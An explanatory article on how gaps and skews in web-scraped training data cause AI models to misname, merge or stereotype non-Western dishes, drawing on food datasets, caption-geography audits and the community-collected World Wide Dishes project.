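# How gaps in training data distort what AI models know and show about non-Western food

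## What under-representation and flattening mean, and why researchers test them on food

AI models learn about food from recipes, photographs, captions and articles, which developers collect mostly from the web. The web documents some countries' cooking far more fully than others', and researchers have asked whether models therefore misidentify dishes, treat different dishes as the same, or show them in stereotyped form. Answers often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: the data are skewed, models do worse on some cuisines, and the skew causes the worse results. A model can handle a dish well despite having seen few examples of it, and mistakes on famous dishes can have causes unrelated to the number of examples.

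### How models learn, and why rare items come out badly

Training data is the text, images and captions from which a model learns. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, begins as billions of random numbers. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that followed, so it is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p approaches zero. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to reduce the average penalty. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this over trillions of fragments.

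A vision-language model relates images to text, for example by naming the dish in a photograph. One common method trains the model to turn each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, so that the lists are more similar for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written prompt. Many of these models learn by removing random noise from captioned pictures, using the caption as a guide. After training, they can make a new picture from pure noise and a prompt.

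Developers rely heavily on web-scraped datasets, which a program gathers automatically from pages that nobody contributed for training. A quality filter, which is an automatic rule or another model, then discards examples that it scores as noisy or badly captioned. In the remaining data, a few items appear very often, while a great many, called the long tail, hardly appear at all.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness of models on rare facts to several points in this process. The simplest reason is that a fact's expected effect on the model's numbers is proportional to its share of the text. A fact that appears a thousand times less often has about a thousandth of the effect, and updates from more common material can overwrite it. Training also usually favors generic guesses. If a sentence about a family lunch ends in the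 name of a little-known bean dish, a model that spreads its probability over "rice", "stew" and "chicken" gets a high penalty on that sentence but a low one on thousands of others like it, so its average penalty barely changes. Rare names are also at a disadvantage because the software that cuts text into fragments keeps common English words whole and splits unfamiliar ones into several pieces.

How often a name appears in training data can by itself lead a model to wrong answers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, trained small models on natural text mixed with practice sentences, then asked which of two countries was larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country had appeared more often in the training text. Choosing this way favors France over Brazil, although Brazil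 has about fifteen times the area. The tendency was much weaker when the researchers balanced the natural text so that each country appeared about equally often. With unbalanced text, it weakened during training but never disappeared, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. The study tested countries rather than dishes, but the researchers deliberately changed the frequencies, which most studies of food do not do.

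Later training does not easily repair the gap. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on new documents and found that an entity's frequency was the strongest predictor of whether they learned updated facts about it. No model learned the facts about several rare entities, and the models forgot even those about frequent entities after a few passes. Image models have a similar weakness. According to *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025), they often draw "a bird" well but tend to blur or misdraw "a Mountain Bluebird".

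### Under-represented compared with what

A culture is under-represented in a dataset when its items appear there less often, or in less detail, than you would expect from a stated reference, such as population. The result depends on the reference. Chan and colleagues counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, a language model whose data anyone can inspect. China has far more mentions in total, but Luxembourg has more per person, with ten for each of its roughly 0.7 million inhabitants compared with one for every three of China's roughly 1.4 billion. France has 211.5 million mentions and Brazil 67.3 million, so France leads by a factor of three in total, about ten per inhabitant, and nearly fifty per square kilometre.

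A claim that a country's dishes are under-represented can be checked only against a stated reference, such as how many people eat them, how often they eat them, or how many distinct dishes the country has. These references can lead to different conclusions. A dataset with a hundred food photographs from every country treats countries equally but gives Iceland several thousand times as many photographs per person as India. A festival dish that a few villages cook once a year may belong in a catalogue of the world's dishes but have almost no place in a dataset meant to reflect everyday meals.

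### Flattening

Flattening is the loss of real distinctions. Mwesigwa (2025) describes it in *Against 'softmaxing' culture* as averaging rich differences into generic expressions. With food, it takes three forms: distinct dishes are merged into one entry, a generic dish replaces a particular one, or different dishes all appear in the same stereotyped style.

Three Nigerian dishes are a clear example of different dishes collapsing into one entry. Adalu is a Yoruba dish of beans and maize. Úkwà, a porridge of African breadfruit seeds, and akìdì, a dish of black-eyed beans, are both Igbo. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) presents World Wide Dishes, a dataset of dishes gathered from volunteers around the world. The dataset has a separate entry for each of the three, and a local contact of the project confirmed that they are different dishes. The English word "pottage"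 covers all three, but in Nigeria it names a category, much as "soup" or "stew" does.

*WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of 2,414 dishes from Wikipedia to test vision-language models. The list has one entry for pottage, assigned to many countries and illustrated with a potato pottage with truffle, while Italy has ten entries for stuffed pasta, with regional details and a precise name for each. *WorldCuisines* draws on Wikipedia's own lists of dishes but omits any dish without its own page, so its coverage of a cuisine depends on how much Wikipedia's volunteers have written about it. Magomere and colleagues found that a country's number of entries tends to rise with the share of its population that uses the internet.

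The comparison is limited because it uses only one chosen case from each country, and Italy may well have more named stuffed pastas than Nigeria has pottages. It also concerns a dataset, so it does not show that any model confuses adalu with úkwà. But a coarse list can hide such confusion. If a model labels a photograph of adalu "pottage", a marker using this list would have to accept the answer.

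Writing about streets and public spaces in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) makes a general distinction between misclassification, which is an error relative to a set of labels, and flattening, which can lie in the labels themselves. Mushkani accepts that any computer system needs categories and therefore some simplification, provided that its scope is limited, its makers document the alternatives they know of, and the people affected can get it revised. By that standard, "pottage" is acceptable as a heading as long as it doesn't replace the dishes listed under it.

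Image models can show a generic dish in place of a particular one, as happened with banku, a Ghanaian ball of fermented maize and cassava dough. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) prompted an image model with only the word "banku", and it produced a picture of a bank. When they added "Ghana", it produced a picture of a man. It produced food only when the prompt added that banku is a type of dumpling, and to a Ghanaian viewer the food looked like a generic dumpling.

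Rege and colleagues also measured the problem by comparing pictures generated from a dish's name with pictures generated from its category word. They took high similarity as a sign that the model had learned the dish. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 and banku 0.49. But if a model's default dumpling looks much like a pieróg, pierogi will score high for that reason alone, and a model that drew every dish as the same generic dumpling would score highest. Across the whole benchmark, the measure's rank correlation with human ratings of likeness was between 0.12 and 0.38, depending on the image model and the software that compared the pictures.

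A stereotyped style can persist even when the dish is right. Magomere and colleagues showed generated pictures to community reviewers, people who judge a model's output about food from the place they come from. The pictures repeatedly showed African dishes in rough clay bowls, regardless of whether people would serve them that way.

Researchers therefore distinguish capability bias, a difference in accuracy between groups or regions, from representational bias, a pattern of demeaning, stereotyped or erasing portrayal. They look for capability bias in disaggregated accuracy, a separate score for each country, cuisine or group instead of one average. Representational bias may not show up in any accuracy score. For example, a model could get a perfect accuracy score for its drawings of a Cameroonian soup and still stereotype the dish by always showing it in a clay pot.

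Stereotypes can also come from sources other than the pictures in the training data. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) treat a stereotype as a subtype of flattening, in which the portrayal is narrow and its few features are clichés. They studied how a language model in commercial image systems rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, a step users rarely see. The rewriting added far heavier cultural marking for non-Western settings than for the United States. The researchers then gave original and rewritten prompts to image models that have no such step, and found that the rewriting itself was a cause of stereotyping. That comparison covered only English prompts for four countries, and food was not among the study's fourteen subject areas. The rewriter also has its own training data, so skewed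 data may still be the underlying cause, but it is impossible to tell from the finished picture alone which model's data is responsible.

### Why food, and where it misleads

Magomere and colleagues chose food because everybody eats and every society has its own relationship to eating. Food is also practical to test. Dishes have names, so answers are easy to mark. Many look distinctive; Winata and colleagues note that a dumpling's shape can signal its cultural background. Dishes also vary within countries, so a test can go below the national level. Food also seems to be hard for models. Riabi, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Anthropology of Food*, cite earlier work in which language models did worse on cuisine than on education or holidays. They attribute this to food knowledge being local and less documented.

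The same local character makes food hard to grade. Eru, a Cameroonian soup from the Bayangi people, is also eaten in Nigeria, with slight variations, as afang. A list can count these as one dish or two, and either choice will look wrong to someone. Recipes also vary between households. Magomere and colleagues let contributors describe each dish as they saw fit and did not attempt a definitive taxonomy.

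Migration and trade also spread dishes beyond the places where they began. Using order data published by food-delivery companies, Riabi and colleagues report that pizza is a staple in India and the United Arab Emirates, and that Canadians frequently order Indian dishes such as butter chicken. Asking where people eat a dish is therefore different from asking where it began. National labels also hide differences within countries. The United States, for example, has African American and Latin American food traditions that no single "American cuisine" describes.

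Food names cause problems of their own. "Jelly" is a fruit spread in the United States and a gelatinous dessert in Britain. Names from other languages can have several English spellings, with or without accents, and when Magomere and colleagues matched their dishes against WorldCuisines, they could not always tell whether a small difference in spelling meant a different dish. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, did not generate images of some dishes because their names sound like objectionable English words, a problem that more training photographs would not have solved. One such dish was *maharagwe ya nazi*, kidney beans in coconut milk, which is common in Kenya and Tanzania.

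Cuisines vary so much internally that Rege and colleagues advise against scoring "American food" against "Nigerian food". They instead compare dishes of the same type, such as dumplings, across cuisines. This is sensible, but it still requires someone to decide which dishes belong to each type, such as whether banku counts as a dumpling.

### "Non-Western" as a category

Papers in this field use "non-Western" loosely for places outside Europe, North America and Australasia. The label covers Japanese and Chinese cooking, which are extensively documented online, as well as West and Central African cooking, much of which has little documentation. Entries in WorldCuisines are concentrated in Asia, Europe and North America, so dividing them into Western and non-Western would group Asia, one of the best-covered continents, with the neglected regions. Western items can also be rare in training data.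 When Rege and colleagues tested pottery, DALL-E 3 missed details of a Greek amphora.

Even within a heavily documented cuisine, AI models can be much more accurate on some regions than on others. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on food questions with four options, where random guessing would score 25%. Leading models scored 94 to 97% across the general tasks, but none exceeded 56% at assigning dishes to the right Chinese regional cuisine. Accuracy was 78% for Sichuan and 19% for Anhui, which is worse than random guessing. The Anhui figure is rough because the whole benchmark has only 200 Chinese dishes, all from one recipe website. The models also placed dishes 7 to 18 percentage points more accurately from their names alone than from their pictures, so missing knowledge doesn't explain all the errors.

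## Where food images and recipes in training data come from

Models learn about food from two kinds of dataset. Researchers build food datasets of thousands to millions of pictures or recipes to train and test programs that name dishes or estimate calories. Developers of general vision-language and text-to-image models use far larger datasets scraped from the web, in which food is one subject among thousands.

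People who build a food dataset usually start from a list of dish names, search for pictures of each, remove the bad ones, settle the labels and set some examples aside for testing. A dish can drop out at any of these steps, and a different person or program often makes the decisions at each one.

### The list of dish names

Food-101, one of the most widely used food datasets, came from the Computer Vision Lab at ETH Zurich in 2014. Wang, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Scraping Social Media Photos Posted in Kenya and Elsewhere*, explain that its makers took the 101 most popular dishes with consistent names on foodspotting.com, a site where diners shared photographs, and drew 1,000 pictures of each at random. The selection therefore depended on what the site's users ordered and posted, and a popular dish could be left out if they spelled its name in several ways. Every dish on the list has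 the same number of pictures, so the gaps in Food-101 are missing dishes rather than dishes with too few pictures.

*Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) uses sixteen of the names, including beef carpaccio, Caesar salad, nachos, edamame and samosa. Another of the sixteen is "dumplings", a category word like "pottage" in WorldCuisines, so pictures of Polish pierogi and Nepali momo would have to carry the same label.

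*Deep learning approaches in food recognition* (2020) describes UPMC Food-101, from a Paris university, as having the same 101 classes as the Zurich set and about as many images. The images are different and came from Google image search, according to *A Survey on Food Computing* (2018). The 101 class names cover little of what people cook. For *Recipe1M+*, Marín, Biswas and colleagues (2018) searched for these names in the titles of about a million online recipes and could label only 13% of them. Adding frequent two-word phrases such as "chicken salad" and "chocolate cake" raised the share to half, and they put all the remaining recipes into a single background class.

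Researchers in East Asia drew up their own lists of dishes. UEC-Food100 and UEC-Food256, from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, consist mostly of popular Japanese dishes. VireoFood-172, from City University of Hong Kong, covers Chinese dishes and has 110,241 pictures, slightly more than Food-101. Wang, Jalal and colleagues compared eleven earlier datasets of dish types and found none that covered African food. Six mixed Asian, European and American food, two covered Japanese food, two covered Chinese food, and one covered both European and American food.

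A list taken from Wikipedia has its own bias. For *Mitigating Cross-modal Representation Bias for Multicultural Image-to-Recipe Retrieval* (2025), Wang, Ngo and colleagues at Singapore Management University wanted a dataset from five Asian countries for matching food photographs to recipes. They took dish titles from English Wikipedia's lists and searched for them on Cookpad, a site where home cooks post recipes.

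| Country | Dish titles searched | Recipes with pictures | Recipes per title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 310 | 24,766 | 80 |
| Thailand | 182 | 23,781 | 131 |
| Malaysia | 112 | 18,848 | 168 |
| Vietnam | 102 | 20,846 | 204 |
| India | 70 | 16,601 | 237 |

India has about five times Indonesia's population but got less than a quarter as many search terms. The gap in recipes is much smaller, because each Indian search term returned about three times as many. The dataset therefore has plenty of Indian recipes, but they belong to few dishes, and counting only recipes would miss most of this problem. Wang, Ngo and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the number of dish titles on Wikipedia's lists and the number of recipes their searches retrieved. Wikipedia-based lists have gaps elsewhere too. For example, Magomere and colleagues gathered 462 dishes that they could not find in WorldCuisines.

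### Where the pictures and recipes come from

*Food recognition and recipe analysis* (2018) roughly divides food datasets into large ones, which mostly come from the web, and smaller ones, for which researchers often take the photos themselves.

Recipe1M+ is the main example of the first kind. Marín and colleagues first scraped more than a million recipes and about 800,000 pictures from "over two dozen popular cooking websites". They don't name the sites in their paper or break the recipes down by cuisine. Wang, Ngo and colleagues call the dataset's cuisines Western-dominated but give no count.

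In the second phase, the team searched Google Images for each recipe's title and kept the top 50 results. They downloaded over 47 million pictures, removed more than 32 million exact duplicates and then many near-duplicates, and finished with 13.7 million. This raised the average from under one picture per recipe to 13. But the pictures chosen for each dish now depended on Google's ranking, which in turn depended on how the recipe sites had worded the titles. The team also removed pictures if a program confidently detected a face in them, which would exclude many scenes of people cooking or eating.

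For *Nutrition5k*, Thames, Karpur and colleagues (2021) at Google Research collected their own images because they wanted exact calorie counts, which web photographs can't supply without the weight of the food. They added items to a plate one at a time in a cafeteria, weighing and filming the plate after each addition. They then calculated its nutrients from the cafeteria's recipes and a US government food database. This gave them very precise labels for about 5,000 dishes, but the researchers acknowledge that using a single cafeteria skewed the food towards "mostly western style dishes".

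Wang, Jalal and colleagues looked for Kenyan food on Instagram by searching captions for 38 popular food names in Kiswahili, which Kenyan experts had given them. They also downloaded posts from locations across Kenya for 20 days in March 2019 and picked out 52,000 pictures of food. Only 1,914 of those pictures, under 4%, had a caption that named the food, so a search by name would have missed nearly all of them.

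That figure matters beyond Kenya because general models learn the names of dishes largely from captions. If people seldom name everyday food when they post it, a model can have little to learn the names from, even when a country has plenty of food photographs online. Photogenic food is also overrepresented on social media. The Kenyan pictures most often showed cakes and roasted meats, which may reflect what people like to photograph more than what they eat.

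The main collections compare as follows:

| Dataset | Made at | Source of pictures | Food covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | ETH Zurich | foodspotting.com | Mixed Asian, European and American |
| UPMC Food-101 | Université Pierre et Marie Curie, Paris | Google image search | The same 101 dishes |
| UEC-Food100 and 256 | University of Electro-Communications, Tokyo | The web | Mostly Japanese |
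| VireoFood-172 | City University of Hong Kong | Web image search | Chinese |
| Recipe1M+ | MIT, with institutes in Qatar and Barcelona | Cooking websites and Google image search | Mainly Western, with no published count |
| Nutrition5k | Google Research | One campus cafeteria | Mostly Western |
| KenyanFood13 | Boston University, with a co-author in Nairobi | Instagram | Kenyan |
| Cookpad retrieval set | Singapore Management University | Cookpad | Indonesian, Malaysian, Thai, Vietnamese, Indian |

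### What cleaning and labelling remove

Local experts chose 38 foods for the Kenyan dataset, but Instagram had too few usable pictures of most of them. A search by name found about 40,000 posts, of which roughly 10,000 contained no food. The rest were spread unevenly, with 9,142 pictures of bhaji and 316 of mukimo, a mash of potatoes and greens. Only 15 foods had more than 500 pictures. The researchers kept 13 foods with at least 200 usable pictures each and checked every remaining picture by hand, which left 8,174.

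The minimum was reasonable for training a program to recognise dishes, because a program can't learn a dish from a handful of examples. But any fixed minimum removes the foods with the fewest examples, and anyone who downloads the finished dataset sees 13 well-documented foods and no trace of the other 25.

Some losses come from routine text processing. Marín and colleagues deleted all non-ASCII characters (everything except unaccented English letters, digits and common symbols) from their recipes. Applied literally, that rule removes very little from an English-language recipe site, but it turns *úkwà* into "kw" and leaves almost nothing of a recipe in Thai or Arabic script.

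The researchers used stricter criteria for their nutritional data, and only about one recipe in twenty met them. Every ingredient needed a number and a measurable unit, such as a cup, a gram or a pound, so a recipe that called for greens by the bunch was excluded. Each ingredient then had to match an entry in a US Department of Agriculture database. The researchers don't report pass rates by cuisine, but recipes with ingredients that Americans rarely buy would plausibly fail more often.

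Different versions of a dish can also share a label. About 20% of the recipes in Recipe1M+ share a title with another recipe, but recipes with the same title typically differ by 16 ingredients. The team searched for pictures by title and divided the results evenly among all the recipes with that title, so a photograph of one cook's version could illustrate another's.

To check how much noise the image search added, the researchers showed paid online workers 3,455 such recipes, each with one original picture and one from the search. The workers preferred the original 28.1% of the time and the search result 23.8%, accepted both 45.8% of the time and rejected both 2.4%. On average, the search added little noise. But this average covers mostly familiar food, so it is weak evidence about rare dishes, and workers who don't know a dish may accept any plausible picture of it.

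More recent datasets try to record more than a dish's name. *MM-Food-100K* (2025), a public sample of 100,000 pictures from a collection of about 1.2 million, includes ingredients, portion sizes and cooking methods. The dataset's paper still lists insufficient diversity among the recurring gaps in public food datasets.

### The test split

Researchers hold back some examples, usually from the same pool as the training examples, to measure how well a trained model does. Marín and colleagues used 70% of their data for training and split the rest between tuning and testing. Thames and colleagues set aside 10% of their dishes and made sure that pictures of the same plate never appeared in both the training and test sets, so a model couldn't score well by memorizing a plate. Their model estimated calories more accurately than professional nutritionists did, but all the dishes came from one cafeteria,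 so the comparison covers only that cafeteria's food.

The same limit applies to Food-101, on which a 2018 system reached 90% accuracy. Dishes the makers left out when they chose the names are also missing from the test, so a model that can't recognize them doesn't lose accuracy.

Wang, Ngo and colleagues instead deliberately tested on dishes that were absent from the training data. They chose less popular dishes, based on a popularity ranking from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the number of recipes on Cookpad. A model then had to find the right recipe for each photograph. With the best of their three starting models, before the team's own improvements, the right recipe had a median rank of 5.9 for Thai food and 74.8 for Indian food.

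The researchers suggest that the amount of training data partly explains such gaps. India did have the least, with 10,618 training examples. But Indonesia had the most, with 18,001, and still did worse than Malaysia, which had 13,099. The researchers think Malaysia benefited from dishes it shares with Indonesia. The recipes were also in different languages, and the starting models may have handled some languages better than others. Five countries are too few to separate these causes.

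### The large image-caption collections

General models learn from collections that nobody compiled from a list of dishes, so the contents reflect who publishes online. As early as 2017, an audit found that ImageNet and Open Images, two standard image datasets at the time, over-represented North America and Europe.

Basu, Bahl and colleagues examined three much larger collections in *Where Do Images Come From?* (February 2026). The first was the English part of Re-LAION, a safety-filtered version of LAION-5B, which is the public dataset used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Re-LAION and the second collection, DataComp1B, both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The third, CC12M, comes from Google's own crawlers.

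The team chose 20 everyday subjects, such as houses, roads, kitchens and flags, and sampled up to a million captions per subject from each collection. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out any place name in a caption. A program looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places, and the language model used those matches and the rest of the caption to choose a country. This helps with names such as Cambridge, which is a city in both Britain and the United States. A separate classifier then removed pictures that didn't show the subject.

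On 5,000 captions that the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method assigned were right, and it found 93% of the countries it should have. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, which makes it less likely that the method misses poorer places. But those sentences came from Wikipedia and were probably tidier than web captions.

The United States, Britain and Canada together accounted for 48.0% of the captions with an identifiable country. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American ones for 1.8%. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and South America about a twentieth, so Africa's share of the captions was about a fifth of its share of the world's population, and South America's was about a third. Twelve of the fifteen most frequent countries were the same in all three collections, but two of the collections come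 from Common Crawl, so this is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Countries with a higher total GDP tended to have more captions, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation). In Re-LAION, the correlation was only 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users. The link with GDP doesn't establish a cause, but it is consistent with a web full of property listings and pages for hotels and shops.

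For eight subjects, the researchers also compared a country's share of captions with real-world figures, such as coastline length for beaches. They called a country under-represented if its share of captions was less than two thirds of its real-world share. On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented in Re-LAION, ranging from 4.9% for islands to 56.2% for mountains.

These percentages cover less than half of each collection, because 55% to 58% of the captions had no identifiable location. Nobody knows whether the pictures with those captions follow the same pattern. The researchers tested two programs that guess a location from the picture itself, but the better one named the right country for only 20% of kitchen pictures.

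The researchers also deliberately left out broad categories such as food and festivals because these take different forms in different cultures. The study's 3.8% figure for Africa therefore can't be assumed to apply to food pictures in training data. Captions of dishes may differ from captions of houses, since a word like "banku" points to Ghana without any place name.

Of the 20 subjects studied in Re-LAION, kitchens were the closest to food and the most geographically concentrated. Fifteen countries accounted for 92.8% of the kitchen captions that had a location, compared with 77.2% across all subjects. But 83% of kitchen captions had no location, and many of the pictures may be advertisements for worktops.

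### Why more pictures need not mean more variety

Basu and colleagues also asked whether countries with more pictures had more varied ones. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures in a set. A program calculates how similar each pair of pictures is and puts the results in a table. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table after each entry is divided by the number of pictures. A hundred copies of one photograph score 1, fifty copies each of two completely dissimilar photographs score 2, and a hundred completely dissimilar photographs score 100.

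In Re-LAION, countries with more pictures usually had more varied ones, though there were many exceptions (the average correlation was 0.54). Norway, for example, had more pictures than Mexico but less variety. Its captions mostly described mountains, scenic views and bridges, while Mexico's covered a wider range of themes, including police, the state and migrants.

Adding pictures of a dish could fail in the same way. Ten thousand restaurant photographs of jollof rice, all in the same white bowl, would make the dish common in a dataset without teaching a model how families serve it. Varied images can still be unfair, as the Mexican themes suggest. The score also relies on CLIP, which learned from web pictures and may distinguish familiar scenes more finely than unfamiliar ones.

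### Languages

Much of the imbalance depends on the language of the captions. South America accounted for under 2% of the locations identified in Re-LAION's English captions but 26.4% of those in its Spanish captions, second only to Europe. A developer who trains only on English captions discards most of the South American material before applying any other filter.

The largest collection with published language figures is WebLI-100B, which has 100 billion pairs of pictures and text. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, built it at Google DeepMind. They removed harmful images and personal information but applied no quality or language filter, so the shares should be close to those of the crawl itself. They reported 35 languages, including these:

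| Language | Share of web pages |
|---|---|
| English | 35.4% |
| Japanese | 8.8% |
| Spanish | 8.2% |
| Chinese | 3.5% |
| Indonesian | 3.2% |
| Croatian | 0.284% |
| Hindi | 0.267% |
| Bengali | 0.113% |
| Swahili | 0.046% |
| Telugu | 0.036% |

English pages outnumber Swahili pages by nearly 770 to one. There are more than twice as many pages in Japanese as in Chinese, and slightly more in Croatian, which has a few million speakers, than in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions. Swahili is the only language from sub-Saharan Africa among the 35 languages. Yoruba and Igbo, the languages of the people who cook adalu and úkwà, are not included.

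If pages in every language carry about the same number of pictures, 0.046% of WebLI-100B is roughly 46 million pairs. That is a lot of material, but its influence in training still depends mainly on its share of the collection, for the reasons that Badhe and colleagues gave. A page's language is also an unreliable sign of its food, since many Indian cooks publish recipes in English, and a Swahili page may not be about food at all.

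Common filters further reduce the cultural range of the data. For comparison, the team used CLIP to select 5 billion pairs with English text, a twentieth the size of the full collection, and models trained on that selection did worse on tests of cultural diversity.

### Who builds the datasets

Several of the food datasets cover food from the places where their makers work. A Tokyo university collected Japanese dishes, a Hong Kong university collected Chinese dishes, and Google Research collected dishes from a campus cafeteria. This pattern suggests that cuisines with few well-funded computer vision laboratories nearby are less likely to get a dataset, but it is based on the affiliations on a handful of papers, not a systematic count of where dataset makers work.

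In two datasets, the source of the food names shaped the contents more than where the researchers worked. Most of the team behind the Kenyan dataset worked in Boston, but its list of foods came from Kenyans. The Singapore team worked much closer to the countries it studied but took its list from English Wikipedia.

Basu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of photographs on Flickr, which found that web-scraped images of African countries often reflect Western perspectives rather than local ones. Visitors therefore probably took some of the photographs whose captions name an African country, so the 3.8% may overstate how much of the material Africans supplied.

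## Dishes collected from the people who cook them

A web crawl can't find a dish that nobody has put online. To see what scraping misses, researchers need a list that doesn't start from the web, and the obvious way to get one is to ask people what they eat. World Wide Dishes, the dataset with separate entries for adalu, úkwà and akìdì, took this approach. Magomere and colleagues present its contents, and *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gathered them.

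### How the team collected the dishes

Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, a South African researcher at Oxford, started the project in October 2023, and the organisers ran a month-long campaign for contributions in April 2024. On a website, contributors confirmed they were over 18, agreed to take part and chose a dish from their own background. They filled in a form with fields for the dish's name in the local language, the country and region, the cultural group, the ingredients, the time of day and occasion when people eat it, and the utensils and drinks that go with it. They could add a photograph they had taken themselves and a link to a recipe. Focus groups held before the campaign suggested several of these fields, such as utensils and time of day.

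The organisers relied on community ambassadors, people from each region who shared the form and helped others complete it. Ambassadors pointed out that many people in their regions had only 2G, an old, slow mobile connection, so the organisers built a site that worked on it. About 62% of contributors used a phone. Some people in the Democratic Republic of Congo couldn't get online, so an ambassador typed in their entries.

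Advertising the submission form widely did little to bring in dishes. An Egyptian organiser who kept posting it on social media got fewer than hoped and switched to messaging people one by one. Contributors could translate the consent form approved by Oxford's ethics committee but at first couldn't understand it, partly because of terms such as "cookies", so the organisers wrote a short version that linked to the full one.

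Much of the information came from people who never saw the website. The average participant was about 31, and some realised they didn't know how to cook dishes they had grown up eating, so they called their mothers, sisters and grandmothers. One Cameroonian contributor had looked online first and found no accurate account of some dishes. This is an anecdote, but it's fairly direct evidence of a gap in what's online, because the person searching knew the dishes.

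### What they gathered

The dataset has 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. The true numbers of countries and languages are somewhat lower, because these figures count labels and contributors could describe places and languages in their own words. The country list has separate rows for Burma and Myanmar, and for Côte d'Ivoire and Ivory Coast. The language list has separate rows for Luo and Dholuo, which are the same language, and one of its 131 rows is "Unknown".

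Coverage is very uneven, with 512 dishes from Africa, 172 from Asia, 58 from Europe, 39 from North America, 11 from South America and 3 from Oceania. A few dishes are counted on more than one continent. Forty-three entries on the country list, including Thailand, Vietnam and Peru, have only one dish each.

This uneven coverage comes from snowball sampling, in which each participant passes the form to people they know. Hall and colleagues list ten organisers from nine countries, eight of them from Africa. Those nine countries account for 490 of the 931 country listings. Some countries also depend on very few contributors. On the project's leaderboard, one person had contributed all 33 dishes from the Philippines, and four people had contributed the 85 from Algeria. India has 62 dishes, but the dataset has 48 dish names in Malayalam, the main language of the southern state of Kerala, and only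 four in Hindi.

Magomere and colleagues call the skew acceptable because they set out to reach places underrepresented in scraped datasets. That is a fair defence of the African entries, but it doesn't apply to Oceania, where Papua New Guinea has one dish in the dataset and isn't well documented elsewhere. Language was another barrier. The form was in English, and although browsers could translate it, the team received entries in only one other language, French. With a sample like this, researchers can show that particular dishes exist and ask models about them, but they can't estimate what share of a country's cooking is missing from the web.

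The pictures depend more on the web than the text does. Of the 372 verified images, contributors had supplied only 71, and the other 301 were openly licensed or royalty-free. Many contributors had uploaded pictures from the internet without a suitable licence, and the organisers deleted any whose origin they couldn't establish. Hall and colleagues regret the loss because it left the dataset smaller and less representative than they wanted.

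### How many of the dishes a scraped list lacked

The team checked their dishes against WorldCuisines, the list drawn from Wikipedia. A program compared the names and aliases on the two lists, ignoring capitalization and counting it as a match when one name appeared inside another. It found no match for 462 of the 765 dishes, or 60%.

Spelling differences raise that number. Ignoring capitals doesn't remove accents, so *úkwà* would fail to match *ukwa*. The leaf in eru soup is also called okazi and ukazi, and a dish could look new if the two lists used different names for it. Accepting partial matches lowers the number, because short names can appear inside unrelated words, as "eru" does in "Peruvian". Magomere and colleagues describe their count as a conservative lower bound, but with errors in both directions, the true number could be lower. Someone who knows the dishes would have to check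 a random sample by hand to find out which error is larger.

Elsewhere, the paper gives a smaller figure of at least 415 dishes missing from comparable scraped datasets. There it cites both WorldCuisines and CUBE-1K, a dataset with 517 food entries from eight countries, so the difference is probably dishes that CUBE-1K has and WorldCuisines lacks. The 415 dishes are still 54% of the paper's dataset.

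The gap is also large in the other direction. If each of the 303 matched dishes corresponds to one entry in WorldCuisines, then about 2,100 of that list's 2,414 dishes are missing from World Wide Dishes. Both lists are small samples of the world's cooking, so each would miss many of the other's dishes even if neither were biased.

World Wide Dishes tends to have more dishes from countries where fewer people are online, the opposite of the pattern in WorldCuisines. The researchers see this as a sign that community collection can reach places that scraping doesn't. The trend shows that people in those countries had plenty of dishes to report, but its strength also reflects where the organisers had friends and colleagues.

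The lists also differ in depth, at least for eru, a soup that Magomere and colleagues chose as their example. WorldCuisines has a short description and five photographs. World Wide Dishes has only two photographs, but it names the language, lists the ingredients and records that people eat eru with their fingers, at lunch or dinner, and at celebrations.

None of this shows that a dish is missing from a model's training data. WorldCuisines draws only on Wikipedia, while developers also train models on billions of other pages, including recipe blogs, menus and forum posts, where a dish may appear. Magomere and colleagues infer that their unmatched dishes are probably missing from training data too, partly because developers rely so much on Wikipedia. But some entries in World Wide Dishes link to an online recipe or photograph, so those dishes are on the web. Researchers would have to search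 a model's training text to find out whether it includes a particular dish. The answer may differ for newer models, because developers may have trained them on World Wide Dishes, which has been public since 2024.

### Unpaid work and control over the data

Critics say projects like this extract valuable knowledge from communities, which then have little say in how it is used. World Wide Dishes is open to that charge. Co-author Tẹjúmádé Àfọ̀njá told Koltermann (2025) that the project paid none of its contributors. Running the website cost about $30 a month, and the dataset mainly required the time of the people who made it. Some ambassadors were selective about whom they approached because they were asking friends and relatives to work for free.

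Many people took part anyway, often because they wanted AI systems to work for Africans too. Hall and colleagues are uneasy about relying on that motive. Inviting people to help fill gaps in a model's training data can amount to telling them to take part or be left out. The researchers also doubt that better data can undo exclusion that goes back to colonial rule.

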